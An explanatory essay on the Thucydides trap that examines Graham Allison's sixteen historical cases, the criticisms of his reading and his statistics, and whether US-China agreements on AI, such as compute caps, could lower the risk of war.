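# The Thucydides trap and whether rising and established powers can avoid war by agreeing on technology

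## What the Thucydides trap is and what an agreement would have to do

The Thucydides trap is a term for the heightened risk of war when a rising power threatens to displace an established one. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, brought the term into wide use in the 2010s, chiefly as a warning about the United States and China. It is named after Thucydides, an Athenian general and historian of the fifth century BC, who traced the war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Harvard Kennedy School reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, asked Donald Trump in May 2026 whether their countries could overcome the trap. *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap* (Wang, 2026) quotes Xi as saying in Washington that September that it "can be overcome".

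The two powers might lower the risk of war by agreeing to limit the technology they compete over, above all artificial intelligence (AI). Whether this could work depends on what drives such rivals towards war and what kinds of promises they can keep when nobody can enforce them.

### The sentence in Thucydides

Sparta had long been the leading land power in Greece when Athens, over about half a century, built a naval empire in the Aegean. The two fought from 431 to 404 BC, and Sparta won. In book 1, chapter 23 of his history of the war, Thucydides separates the complaints each side made in public from what he considered the real cause. *Thucydides' Other "Traps"* (Misenheimer, 2019) quotes this passage in Richard Crawley's Victorian translation, which says that the growth of Athenian power, and "the alarm which this inspired in Lacedaemon [Sparta], made war inevitable".

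"Inevitable" is Crawley's word, and other translators chose differently. The Strategist's *The Thucydides Trap … or a trap for young players* (2017) quotes Benjamin Jowett's 1881 translation, in which Athenian power terrified the Spartans and "forced them into war", and Thomas Hobbes's 1628 translation, in which it "necessitated the war". The Greek verb means "to compel". In *Thucydides 1.23.6*, Noonan (1992) points out that Thucydides left out the verb's object, so readers must work out whom the growth of Athens compelled. Jowett supplied the Spartans, but Noonan would supply the Greeks in general, because the war drew in most Greek cities.

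Scholars also disagree about how much choice the sentence leaves to the people involved. Noonan defends reading the war as inevitable in practice, because once distrust had passed a certain point, the only alternative was to submit to a rival city without a fight, and states that saw no evil in fighting would not consider it. Misenheimer finds "inevitable" too strong. Sparta had feared Athens for decades before 431, and it took particular quarrels, over the cities of Corcyra and Potidaea, to turn that fear into this war. Jaffe (2017), in *The Risks and Rewards of Thucydides' History of the Peloponnesian War*, argues that the war became "necessary" when the two sides could no longer see an alternative, though one may still have existed. This reading fits well with a speech later in book 1 of *History of the Peloponnesian War*, where Thucydides has the Athenian leader Pericles tell his fellow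 citizens that "war is inevitable" while they are still deciding how to answer Sparta's demands.

The Greek text is therefore better evidence of strong pressure towards war than of a law of history. The classicist Neville Morley goes further in *Thucydides' Legacy in Grand Strategy*, noting that Thucydides never states general laws of politics in his own voice.

### From one war to a general claim

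The novelist Herman Wouk spoke of a "Thucydidean trap" long before Allison did, referring to the Cold War in *Sadness and Hope*, a lecture for the US Naval War College (Wouk, 1980). According to Misenheimer, the current term first appeared in print in January 2011, when the *New York Times* correspondent David Sanger used it and credited Allison.

Allison (2012) made the argument himself in a newspaper article, *Thucydides's Trap Has Been Sprung in the Pacific*. He wrote that the defining question of the coming decades was whether China and the United States could escape the trap, and that most challenges by a rising power to an established one had ended in war. He was responding to China's conduct in its disputes over the South China Sea and the Senkaku Islands, which he thought less important in themselves than as a sign of what was coming.

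Allison followed with a longer essay in *The Atlantic* in September 2015, available as *The Thucydides Trap* from the Belfer Center, the Harvard research centre he then directed. In it, Allison describes how a rising power comes to feel entitled to more influence and demands it, while the established power grows fearful and more determined to defend the existing order. He argues that under this strain, a crisis the two could otherwise contain can set off a chain of reactions ending in a war neither wanted, as the murder of an Austrian archduke did in 1914.

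The essay also gives the figure that made the idea famous. Allison's team found 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power had threatened to displace a ruling one, and counted 12 that ended in war. Misenheimer notes that Allison's earlier count was 11 of 15. All 16 cases appear in Allison's 2017 book, *Destined for War*, and in the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*. Historians dispute several of them.

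Despite his book's title, Allison argues in the essay that war between the United States and China is not inevitable, since four of the sixteen rivalries ended without it. He does consider war "more likely than not" based on the historical record. In a 2017 Carnegie Council interview about the book, *Graham Allison on "Destined for War"*, he again said that war was not inevitable, but that avoiding it would take painful adjustments by both countries.

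### Rivalry and restraint

A rising power is a state whose relative strength is growing, and an established power is a state whose leading position is threatened by that growth. Before 1914, Germany was the rising power and Britain the established one, which Allison calls the "ruling" power. Relative strength can be hard to judge because different measures give different results. The Belfer Center essay puts China's economy at 10 percent of America's in 1980 and 101 percent in 2014, after adjusting for price differences between the two countries. At market exchange rates, the 2014 figure was 60 percent.

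Fear between two such states can grow even if neither plans to attack. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. For example, the Belfer Center case file recounts that the Hapsburg emperor's general planned a Baltic fleet in the 1620s as a defence against Sweden, and that the Swedish king took the Hapsburg advance as a threat and sent an army into Germany.

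An arms race works the same way, with each side building weapons because the other is, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before the First World War. In a 1907 memorandum, Eyre Crowe, the British Foreign Office's chief Germany watcher, argued that friendly words would not stop that race, because a German navy strong enough to command the sea would threaten Britain's existence whatever Germany intended. In 1910 former US president Theodore Roosevelt asked Kaiser Wilhelm II to consider a moratorium on naval building. The kaiser replied that Germany was committed to a powerful navy, but that war with Britain was unthinkable because he adored England.

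Roosevelt was proposing arms control, an agreement between rivals to limit weapons or military technology. In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a successful arms control treaty in Washington that capped their battleship fleets.

Any such limit raises the problem of cheating. Verification is how each side checks that the other is complying. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. Enforcement is whatever makes a state lose more than it gains by breaking an agreement. A navy that built beyond its quota under the Washington treaty, for instance, could expect its rivals to start building again. Enforcement depends on verification because a state can't respond to a violation it hasn't detected, and verification does little good unless the response would hurt the violator.

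### Three kinds of agreement

Governments use the word "agreement" for arrangements with very different requirements. The least demanding is a shared statement of principle. In 1985 the American president Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and that their countries must never fight one. Such a statement requires no inspections or disarmament. Each government may learn something about how the other thinks, and the statement can make further agreements easier. But it doesn't reduce either side's capabilities, which are the threat for anyone who reasons as Crowe did.

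A standing channel for warnings lets one side reach the other quickly when something goes wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A channel can help contain an incident of the sort Allison fears before either government commits itself to a response, though it does not limit weapons. With AI, one side might use it to say that a damaging cyberattack came from a system its operators had lost control of and that nobody had ordered it, but the other side would still have to decide whether to believe the message.

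A binding limit that can be checked restricts what each side may build or do, in terms precise enough for the other to detect cheating. The 1987 missile treaty, for example, banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles, which inspectors could count. For AI, the limit most often proposed is a cap on compute, the chips and processing that developers use to train and run AI models. Of the three, only a binding limit acts on the shift in capability that frightens the established power.

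A cap on a technology is the most demanding kind of agreement. Each side gives up something it could have built and opens its facilities to a rival, who may learn more there than whether the limit is being kept. The terms must suit both sides while their relative strength is changing, and a cap that freezes today's positions favors the country that is ahead over the one catching up. A government that would gladly sign a statement of principle may therefore have good reasons to refuse a cap, so agreement on a statement is weak evidence that a cap is near.

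### Why nobody can compel two great powers

No authority above the United States and China can force them to keep an agreement. If one company breaks a contract, the other can sue, and the state will seize assets to carry out the judgment. But the UN's International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if they have consented to its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or the use of force, but either country can veto such a decision.

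The United States and China have both resisted international rulings against them. After the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States in 1986 for supporting rebels in Nicaragua, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. When an international tribunal ruled against China's maritime claims in the South China Sea in July 2016, China rejected the decision and, according to Misenheimer, kept building up its island outposts there.

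Rival powers have occasionally had a higher authority to restrain them. In the 1490s the pope helped to keep Spain and Portugal from war over their overseas claims, and the Belfer Center case file attributes much of this to the threat of excommunication, which no Catholic monarch could take lightly. Athens and Sparta, whose war gave the trap its name, are closer to the modern situation because they had no such authority above them. In 445 BC they agreed to a thirty years' peace that provided for arbitration. It lasted about fourteen years, until Sparta went to war despite Athens's offer of arbitration.

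Without an outside enforcer, a treaty between great powers has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps it out of self-interest. A government may comply because it values its rival's restraint, fears that the rival will resume building, or wants to protect its trade and its standing with allies. None of these reasons holds if a government can hide its cheating or gain a decisive advantage before the other side can react.

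### Why AI is the contested technology

These conditions are harder to meet for AI than they were for battleships. AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair them or an army exploit them, so a country that limits its AI may give up medicines and economic growth along with weapons. AI also changes quickly. American and Soviet negotiators took two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972, to agree on their first limits on nuclear missiles, and AI developers go through several generations of models in that time. The United States and China lead the field, so AI is central to their rivalry, but a deal between the two governments could cover most of the world's strongest systems. When Xi spoke of the trap again in September 2026, the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı listed AI, trade and Taiwan among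 the subjects of growing tension between the two countries (*Çin-ABD rekabetinde savaşla sonlanan "Tukidides Tuzağı" kavramı öne çıktı*).

Can a rising power and an established power make war less likely by agreeing to limit a technology they both want, when each must check the other's compliance itself and no one else can punish a breach?

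## Allison's case that rising and ruling powers often fight but need not

Allison thinks that a rising power and an established one are bound to clash but need not go to war. In *The U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Allison (2020) says that confrontation between the United States and China is inevitable but war is not. He complains that readers often miss this distinction, and partly blames his publishers, who moved the question mark in the title of *Destined for War* to the end of the subtitle. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, in a talk that appears in Pekingnology's *Graham Allison & Henry Huiyao Wang on Escaping Thucydides's Trap*, he said that even Thucydides meant "very likely" by "inevitable", not certain.

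### How rivalry turns into war

Allison names three forces that drive such rivals towards war: material reality, psychology and politics. The material change comes first, when one country's economy outgrows the other's and the rising country begins to press on positions that the established power regards as its own. For example, the United States was the main trading partner of every major Asian country when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but by 2020 China had taken its place.

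In *Destined for War*, Allison describes a "rising power syndrome", an enlarged sense of a state's own importance and of the respect it is due, and a "ruling power syndrome", the established power's growing fear and insecurity. Athens and Sparta could each think their own reaction natural. As Athens grew stronger, according to his 2015 essay in *The Atlantic*, Athenians became more conscious of past injustices, quicker to notice disrespect and more insistent on revising old arrangements. The Spartans thought the Athenians unreasonable and ungrateful, since Athens had flourished within the order that Sparta had set up.

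Domestic politics then makes it harder to back down. Allison's rule is that politicians never let a serious political competitor look tougher than they do on national security. A leader who understands the rival country's fears may lose office by acting on that understanding.

The last step usually involves a third party. Each power strengthens its alliances to counter the other, and is then drawn into its allies' quarrels. When two second-rank Greek cities, Corinth and Corcyra, fought each other, Sparta felt it had to defend Corinth, and Athens felt it had to back Corcyra. Without their rivalry, Sparta and Athens might have stayed out of the dispute.

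Allison's main modern example is 1914. Germany began building a great navy in the 1890s to win Britain's respect, but according to the Belfer Center, the navy drove Britain to outbuild Germany and draw closer to France and Russia. Germany also feared a rising power of its own, Russia. German planners expected the Russian army to outnumber theirs three to one by 1917, and new railways had cut the time Russia needed to mobilize from six weeks to two. Many German leaders favored a preventive war, fought now because they expected to be weaker later. When a Serb nationalist killed the heir to the Austrian throne in June, Germany promised Austria its full support, largely because it feared losing its only ally and facing Russia alone. Within five weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. Allison told The Diplomat (2017) that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, could later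 explain the choices behind the war only by saying "Ah, if we only knew."

This account of 1914 also shows that an agreement on one technology might achieve little. A cap on British and German battleships, such as the one Roosevelt suggested to the kaiser, would have eased Britain's fears, but it would not have reduced Germany's fear of the Russian army.

### The sixteen cases

Allison's team tried to find every case since about 1500 in which a rapid shift in power allowed a rising state to threaten a major ruling one. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* explains that a ruling power might lead a region, as the Hapsburgs did in Europe, or a single domain, as Britain did at sea. The researchers relied on leading histories to decide which states were rising and ruling, and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements among historians. They counted a conflict as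 a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year.

| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No war |
| Early 16th century | France | Hapsburgs | War, 1519–59 |
| 16th–17th centuries | Hapsburgs | Ottoman Empire | Several wars, 1526–1699 |
| Early 17th century | Hapsburgs | Sweden | War, 1630–48 |
| Mid-to-late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | Three wars, 1652–74 |
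| Late 17th to mid-18th century | France | Britain | Four wars, 1689–1763 |
| Late 18th to early 19th century | Britain | France | Wars, 1792–1815 |
| Mid-19th century | France and Britain | Russia | War, 1853–56 |
| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | War, 1870–71 |
| Late 19th to early 20th century | China and Russia | Japan | Wars, 1894–95 and 1904–5 |
| Early 20th century | Britain | United States | No war |
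| Early 20th century | Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | War, 1914–18 |
| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France and Britain | Germany | War, 1939–45 |
| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | War, 1941–45 |
| 1940s–1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No war |
| 1990s onwards | Britain and France | Germany | No war |

The claim covers few wars, though some were among the largest in history. The researchers count only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 as wars between a rising and a ruling power. They also admit that scholars have no agreed way to measure national power, and they are looking for more cases, so their total of sixteen may change.

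Allison writes that he built the case file to show how these rivalries work, not for statistical analysis. But he relies on its count when he says war is more likely than not, which is one reason critics have examined the list case by case.

### Three rivalries that stayed peaceful

Spain and Portugal came close to war after Columbus's first voyage, when a rumor spread in Spain that the Portuguese king was preparing a fleet to seize the islands Columbus had found. The pope drew a line across the Atlantic to divide new lands between them, but Portugal rejected it as unfair. In 1494 the two crowns moved the line west in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which also gave Portugal the trade routes to Africa and India. The treaty held even after explorers found that Spain had a much better share of the Americas. Both countries faced the threat of excommunication, and the Belfer Center points out that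 neither could easily afford another war. The treaty divided territory and trade but did not limit how many ships either country could build.

The United States and the Soviet Union fought each other only through proxies, in places such as Korea and Vietnam. The Belfer Center's explanations include fear of nuclear destruction, the distance between the two countries, and reconnaissance that made dangerous misunderstandings less likely. It also credits their cooperation over nuclear weapons, from the arms talks that produced a first treaty in 1972 to the summits of the 1980s, which built some trust.

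Allison sums up what the United States and the Soviet Union learned in five words: caution, communication, constraints, compromise and cooperation. He counts arms control as a constraint, along with the unwritten rule that their uniformed forces must not fire on each other. One compromise was that America accepted Soviet control over Eastern Europe for decades. On this view, the arms control treaties were part of a much wider set of habits.

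The third case is Germany after its reunification in 1990. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, privately feared that the Germans would "get in peace what Hitler could not get in war." According to the Belfer Center, Germany reassured its neighbors by tying its economy to theirs and by choosing not to build armed forces to match its wealth. American protection made that choice easier. The treaty that settled reunification also capped Germany's forces at 370,000 and confirmed that it would not acquire nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. But Germany accepted these limits as a friendly state seeking its neighbors' consent to reunification, and China needs no such consent from the United States.

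### How Britain made room for the United States

Britain's acceptance of American power around 1900 is the closest of the four cases to a peaceful change of leadership. The American economy overtook Britain's in the early 1870s and was larger than the whole British Empire's by 1916. The United States behaved much as Allison would expect of a rising power. In 1895 its secretary of state declared the country "sovereign on this continent", and the American government insisted on arbitration in a border dispute between Britain and Venezuela. Fear of war caused a panic on the New York Stock Exchange. In January 1896 the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, told his finance minister that war with America in the near future had become "something more than a possibility".

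Britain gave way then and repeatedly afterwards. The *Atlantic* essay recounts that when British and German ships blockaded Venezuela in 1902 over unpaid debts, Theodore Roosevelt threatened to use force, and both countries withdrew. Britain also yielded to American demands over territory in Canada, fishing rights and control of the future Panama Canal. By the end of 1903, it had accepted American supremacy in the Western Hemisphere without receiving any concessions in return.

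Britain made a similar concession at sea. Its Two-Power Standard called for as many battleships as its next two largest competitors combined. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, quietly left the United States out of the count, to the dismay of the War Office. The American fleet was still much smaller than Britain's, but its tonnage nearly tripled between 1900 and 1910. In 1901 the minister in charge of the Admiralty said that the Americans could afford to build a larger navy than Britain's if they chose, and that he would never quarrel with them if he could avoid it. Three years later the navy's top admiral called it "an utter waste of time" to prepare for a war that Britain was sure to lose.

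British leaders gave way partly out of affection, but also because they faced more pressing threats closer to home, had an empire to defend and could find no ally against the United States in the Americas. Salisbury even regretted that Britain had missed its chance for a preventive war by staying out of the American Civil War, when it could still have cut the United States down to what he called "manageable proportions". But Britain benefited from its restraint after war broke out in 1914, when American loans, supplies and eventually troops helped it defeat Germany.

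Allison concludes from this that an established power should separate its "vital" interests from its "vested" ones, the positions it has grown used to holding. This distinction helps to explain why Britain accommodated the United States but not Germany. It could give up primacy in the Caribbean, but it could not tolerate a hostile navy in control of the North Sea.

No treaty capped the two countries' ocean-going fleets while this was happening. They accepted a limit on battleships only in 1922, nearly two decades after Britain had conceded the main points in dispute. This suggests that rivals can avoid war without arms control, and that a limit may be easier to agree on once they have settled their political quarrels. But it's only one case, and Britain had another enemy. Allison doubts that the United States and China will find it so easy. In the *Atlantic* essay, he asks whether it is less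 likely that China will demand a smaller role in its nearby seas than the United States once did in the Caribbean, or that the United States will share its predominance in the western Pacific.

### Twelve clues for peace

Allison devotes the last third of *Destined for War* to ways of avoiding war, according to Science for Peace, and offers twelve "clues". Several come straight from the peaceful cases:

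- A higher authority can help to settle a rivalry, as the pope did.
- Economic, political and security institutions can restrain a state, as they did Germany.
- Shrewd leaders distinguish what their country needs from what it wants.
- Timing matters, because a power shift closes off options that were once open.
- A shared culture can help to prevent conflict.

Another four clues concern nuclear weapons, which Allison regards as the one real break with earlier history. He argues that all-out war is madness under mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. War between nuclear superpowers is therefore "no longer a justifiable option". Leaders must still be prepared to risk a war they cannot win, since a rival could otherwise force them to give up one position after another. The remaining clues are that close economic ties make war more damaging,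 that alliances can drag a great power into war, and that each country's performance at home will decide the contest.

The clues about nuclear weapons are the most relevant to an agreement. If neither country can survive a war, each has a reason to want the other to be careful, so they have something to negotiate about even if they trust each other on nothing else. The clue about risking war implies that an agreement can't replace deterrence, because a state that would never accept any risk of war could not punish a violation. The first clue is of little help because Washington and Beijing answer to no higher authority.

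Allison does not present the clues as a finished plan. In the 2015 essay he called China's rise "a chronic condition" that the two countries would have to manage over a generation. By 2020 he had identified nine possible "avenues of escape" from the trap, but found none compelling enough to embrace fully.

### Kissinger and Allison on AI

Allison wrote about AI with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state who had helped negotiate the first Soviet-American arms treaties. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) argue that the United States and China have a brief opportunity to restrain the most dangerous uses of AI, because only these two countries have the talent and computing power to train the most advanced models. They reject proposals to pause AI, abolish it or hand control of it to a global body. They write that all of these would require leading states to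 give up sovereignty, and that no great power has ever forgone a technology it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

They look instead for what they call "islands of shared interests". The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and each wanted the other to guard its arsenal against terrorists and rogue officers. The two countries could therefore cooperate on both points while still racing for superiority.

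Kissinger and Allison give three reasons why AI will be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies lead its development, and they are likely to give too little weight to national interests. AI is digital, so inspectors can't count it as they count missiles. It also advances too fast for negotiations that last decades, so Kissinger and Allison want governments to act before their armed forces come to depend on it.

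Their proposals are modest compared with the danger they describe. They asked President Joe Biden and Xi to meet privately and explain how each assessed the risks and what each was doing to prevent catastrophic uses at home and stop companies from exporting the risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise the two leaders. In the United States, a national commission would propose mandatory safeguards for American companies, including testing new models for extreme risks before release. Later, formal negotiations would aim to create an international framework and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs.

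These are mostly steps towards an agreement, and their reasoning helps to explain why. They note that limits on nuclear weapons emerged where each side could check what the other was doing, and they think AI is much harder to observe. The nuclear record therefore supports their call for talks better than it supports any hope of an early cap.

A year later, in *The National Insecurity of AI*, Allison (2024) was more doubtful about the nuclear comparison. The 2023 article had called the differences between AI and nuclear weapons at least as significant as the similarities, and he now called the differences more important. He reported that American national security experts agreed almost unanimously that the United States must remain the leader in AI, and noted that Xi had the same ambition for China. He still wanted the two countries to explore arms control. He pointed out that each superpower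 in the Cold War would have preferred to be the only country with nuclear weapons, but its second choice was to have one nuclear rival rather than many. The United States even had an interest in the Soviet Union developing electronic locks to prevent an unauthorized launch.

He stressed the domestic obstacle to limiting AI. He called nationalizing the leading AI companies "sheer fantasy" and predicted that, short of a major catastrophe, the American government would be no more successful at limiting AI than it had been at limiting social media. If he is right, an American president who agreed on a limit with China could still have trouble carrying it out.

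### Allison's view in 2026

In 2026 Allison was gloomy about the long run but more hopeful about the months ahead. "Thucydides nailed it", he said at Davos in January, in a transcript published by Geopolitechs as *Graham Allison at Davos*. He thought a permanent settlement unlikely, but found it promising that Trump understood how terrible a nuclear war would be. In Caixin's *Graham Allison Sees ‘Mutual Deterrence’ Stabilizing China-U.S. Relations* (2026), he warned that the international security order was at greater risk than ever before in his listeners' lifetimes. In mid-2025 he had said in *An Interview with Graham Allison on a Trump-Xi Deal* that both countries might be more careful because each controlled supplies the other needed.

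Xi's question to Trump in May about the trap encouraged Allison further. At a World Economic Forum panel in Dalian, China, in June, he praised the Beijing summit for starting with the right diagnosis. The leaders now spoke of "constructive strategic stability". Allison admitted that they had not yet defined the phrase, but he hoped that as many as four meetings during the year would give it some content. As for whether two leaders could sustain this over the long run, he imagined Thucydides would wish them good luck.

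Allison told the panel that structural pressure determined about 75 percent of the outcome and human choice the other 25 percent. In Munich the year before, he had put the structural share at 75 or 80 percent, and had also spoken of a 75 percent chance that things would go badly, which is a different claim. Twelve of the sixteen cases ended in war, which is 75 percent, but that count doesn't measure how much structure and leaders' choices each contributed to the outcomes. The figure is best read as his way of saying that leaders have some room to act, though not much.

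He still saw AI as a contest between two countries, telling the Dalian audience that the United States and China make the leading systems and other countries adopt them. *‘Looming dangers’ under China-US ties* (Cao, 2026), which covers the same meeting, reports his remark that both governments recognize that some uses of AI may be bad for both of them. He and Kissinger had hoped to build on this kind of shared interest. In the Cold War, such interests led Washington and Moscow to hold talks years before either accepted a limit on its missiles.

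## The case that the historical pattern is not real

Allison's warning depends on his reading of Thucydides and on his count of twelve wars in sixteen rivalries. Critics dispute both. Several accept that the United States and China could go to war but deny that the historical record supports his conclusions.

### Whether Thucydides described such a trap

In *Destined for War*, Athens and Sparta both do their best to keep the peace, and Pericles prepares for war only because the public pushes him to. The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner (2023) argues in *Addressing the China Challenge* that this is the opposite of what Thucydides wrote. In the *History*, both cities chose to fight. Pericles rejects compromise and persuades his more cautious fellow citizens to vote for war, and the Spartans later admit that they were wrong to refuse arbitration.

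Kirshner thinks Thucydides warned of a different trap, in which great powers bring disaster on themselves by trying to take more than they need. Most of the *History* covers events after the fighting began. Thucydides admired Pericles and blamed the ruin of Athens on its later overreach, above all the invasion of Sicily sixteen years into the war, which Allison's book passes over.

Steve Chan, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, doubts that the ancient case resembles the modern one. Athens grew strong partly by making other Greek cities pay tribute, so Sparta may have feared Athenian conquest more than Athenian strength. Chan (2021) points out in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* that China has grown mainly through its own economy. He also asks what the United States and China could want badly enough to risk nuclear destruction.

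Allison's defenders concede some of this. McKinney (2017), in *Straw Men and the Thucydides Trap*, agrees that Allison's interpretation has problems but denies that they invalidate the rest of his argument. Even Kirshner accepts that Thucydides saw the shift in power as a basic cause of the war, and Engelsberg Ideas' *Thucydides was a Realist* calls power the "main currency" of the *History*.

McKinney was answering the historian Arthur Waldron, who took the trap to mean that established powers are fated to attack rising ones. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *There is no Thucydides Trap* (2017), Waldron objected that Japan was the rising power when it attacked Russia in 1904 and the United States in 1941. McKinney replied that the term covers any heightened risk of war during a power transition, whoever strikes first. He added that the United States helped provoke the 1941 attack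 by freezing Japanese assets and cutting off fuel at a time when Japan bought about 85 percent of its petroleum from America and the British and Dutch East Indies.

This reply defends the idea by broadening it to fit a war started by either side, which makes it harder to prove wrong. But even if the idea rests on a misreading of Thucydides, that undermines the trap's name more than the evidence for it, because the Peloponnesian War is not one of the sixteen cases.

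Even if the pattern is not real, belief in it may affect what leaders do. Chan's book *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020) is the fullest critique of Allison, and six reviewers debated it with him in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020). One of them, Ayşe Zarakol of Cambridge, compares the trap to the belief of astrologers in sixteenth-century Persia and Mughal India that great rulers were linked to conjunctions of Jupiter and Saturn. Rulers and subjects accepted this belief, so it helped decide who could claim a throne. Leaders who expect rising and established powers to fight might likewise cause a war. Another reviewer, Yuan-kang Wang of Western Michigan University, answers that a warning can just as well make leaders careful. Xi's remarks in 2026 fit Wang's view better, since he described the trap as something to overcome, though public statements are weak evidence of what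 a leader privately expects.

### Which rivalries belong on the list

The more damaging criticism concerns how the cases were chosen. Chan (2018), in *More Than One Trap*, finds no clear rule for including them. He asks why Britain and France count as ruling powers in the 1990s, long after the United States had become the world's leading state. If Germany's peaceful rise past them belongs on the list, he sees no reason to leave out China, whose economy has peacefully overtaken those of Britain, France, Russia and Japan. He also questions whether Japan was anywhere near parity with the United States when it attacked in 1941, since the United States was eight or nine times stronger.

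Jack Levy of Rutgers University objects to Allison's treatment of the First World War as a contest between Britain and Germany. Their naval race was largely over by 1911–12, and relations had improved. Levy argues that Germany mainly feared Russia, a subject Allison covers in a few pages at the end of his chapter. He also relays a complaint that the case file mixes struggles for regional leadership with struggles for world leadership, although the two may carry different risks of war.

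The Belfer Center replies to the charge of selection bias that its researchers tried to include every case since 1500, "the entire universe of cases", and that a complete set can't be an unrepresentative sample. Some of the corrections also would not change the result. If Germany in 1914 was an established power afraid of a rising Russia, the case still combines a power shift with a war.

But a claim to have found every case depends on the rule for identifying one. The researchers looked for rivalries that historians describe as contests between rising and ruling powers. Historians write much more about the causes of great wars than about challenges that faded away, so a search of their books will probably overrepresent wars.

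In 2025, graduate students and faculty at NYU reexamined the history and found 21 cases. They set aside three that they considered mainly dynastic or religious. Of the remaining 18, 12 (67 percent) ended in war. Dropping two such cases from Allison's list left 10 wars in 14 cases, or 71 percent. The replication therefore supports a high war rate, but it used much the same approach as Allison, including the search for cases of rise and rule.

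### What twelve wars in sixteen cases can show

Twelve of the sixteen cases, or 75 percent, ended in war, but sixteen cases are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. The 95 percent Wilson interval, a range of rates reasonably consistent with the sample, runs from about 51 to 90 percent. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation assumes that the cases are a random sample and independent of each other, and they are neither. England or Britain appears in eight of the sixteen, and the Second World War accounts for two of the twelve wars.

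The share of rivalries ending in war also falls sharply after 1945. Of the fourteen that began before then, twelve ended in war, or 86 percent. Neither of the two later ones did. Two cases drawn at random from the sixteen would both be peaceful only one time in twenty, so the change may not be due to chance. Nuclear weapons are an obvious possible explanation, and NYU adds closer trade and better information. Still, two cases are compatible with any war rate from zero to about 66 percent. Great powers have also fought since 1945. Chinese and American troops killed each other in large numbers in Korea.

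A few decisions about disputed cases move the share a long way:

| Change to Allison's list | Wars | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| Leave out Germany in the 1990s | 12 | 15 | 80% |
| Leave out Japan against the United States | 11 | 15 | 73% |
| Leave out that case, the Franco-Prussian War, and Japan's wars with China and Russia | 9 | 13 | 69% |
| Add China's peaceful overtaking of Britain, France, Russia and Japan | 12 | 20 | 60% |

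The fourth row drops two regional contests that Chan and Levy think have no place in a theory about world leadership. Making that change and also adding the four cases in which China overtook another country would give 9 wars in 17 cases, or 53 percent. But the first change applies a stricter rule than Allison's, and the second a looser one. Allison could also reply that passing Britain in economic output is not the same as threatening to displace it. War is not rare under any choice of cases in the table, and the table gives little reason to prefer 75 percent to 60 or 80.

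Even if the count of twelve wars in sixteen rivalries is exact, it doesn't show whether power shifts make war more likely, because every rivalry in the case file involves a shift. Historians would also need to know how often great powers fight when their relative strength is steady. If twelve of sixteen equally bitter rivalries without a shift had also ended in war, the shift would have made no difference. If only four had, rivals would have fought three times as often when power was shifting.

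The Belfer Center found that only six of 95 wars since 1816 fit its criteria. This shows how many wars involved a shift in power between rivals, but not how many rivals with a steady balance of power stayed at peace. Most of the other 89 wars were not between great powers.

A fair comparison would also have to match the rivals in other ways. Chan lists shared borders, arms races, alliances and types of government among the things that may cause or prevent war. The length of a rivalry matters too, since the one between Britain and France from 1689 to 1763 had far more chances to produce a war than one lasting a decade, yet each counts as a single case.

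Allison anticipated this criticism in an appendix to his book, which answers what he calls "Seven Straw Men". Hanania notes in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that the fifth concerns the small number of cases. Allison says he compiled the cases to illustrate how rivalries work, and they can do that without a comparison group, but the lack of one weakens his claim that war is more likely than not.

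### An older theory and its tests

Political scientists had been studying power shifts for decades before Allison. A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). He described the world as a hierarchy in which the dominant state makes rules that benefit itself and its allies. He argued that war becomes likely when a challenger is nearly as strong as the dominant state and is also dissatisfied with those rules. Allison's version does not treat dissatisfaction as a separate condition, so researchers in Organski's tradition complain that he borrowed part of their theory without credit and simplified it.

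Organski's followers usually measure power by economic output and put parity at 80 percent of the leader's strength. It is unclear whether China and the United States are at parity by that test. China had passed the mark by 2014 when output is adjusted for price differences, but not at market exchange rates. Another common index, which also counts population and military size among other factors, puts China ahead since the late 1990s.

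Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980) against the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. They concluded that a challenger attacks after overtaking the leader, whereas Organski had originally expected it to attack before. By 2000, members of the same school were reporting that the risk of war rises before the overtaking and falls after it. Levy considers the timing unresolved. He also rejects the book's claim that great powers fight major wars only during a transition, because they have often fought without one.

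*The War Ledger* treated Germany as the challenger to Britain and left the United States out of the contest for leadership before both world wars. Chan objects that this excluded the clearest change of leadership in modern history, which was peaceful. Levy thinks the book's theory can survive that case, because the United States was broadly content with the British-led order and wanted a larger share in it. This defense is reasonable only if researchers can measure satisfaction without looking at whether war broke out. They have tried the similarity of countries' alliances and the interest rates that governments pay, but both measures have met strong objections, and most tests of the theory leave out dissatisfaction.

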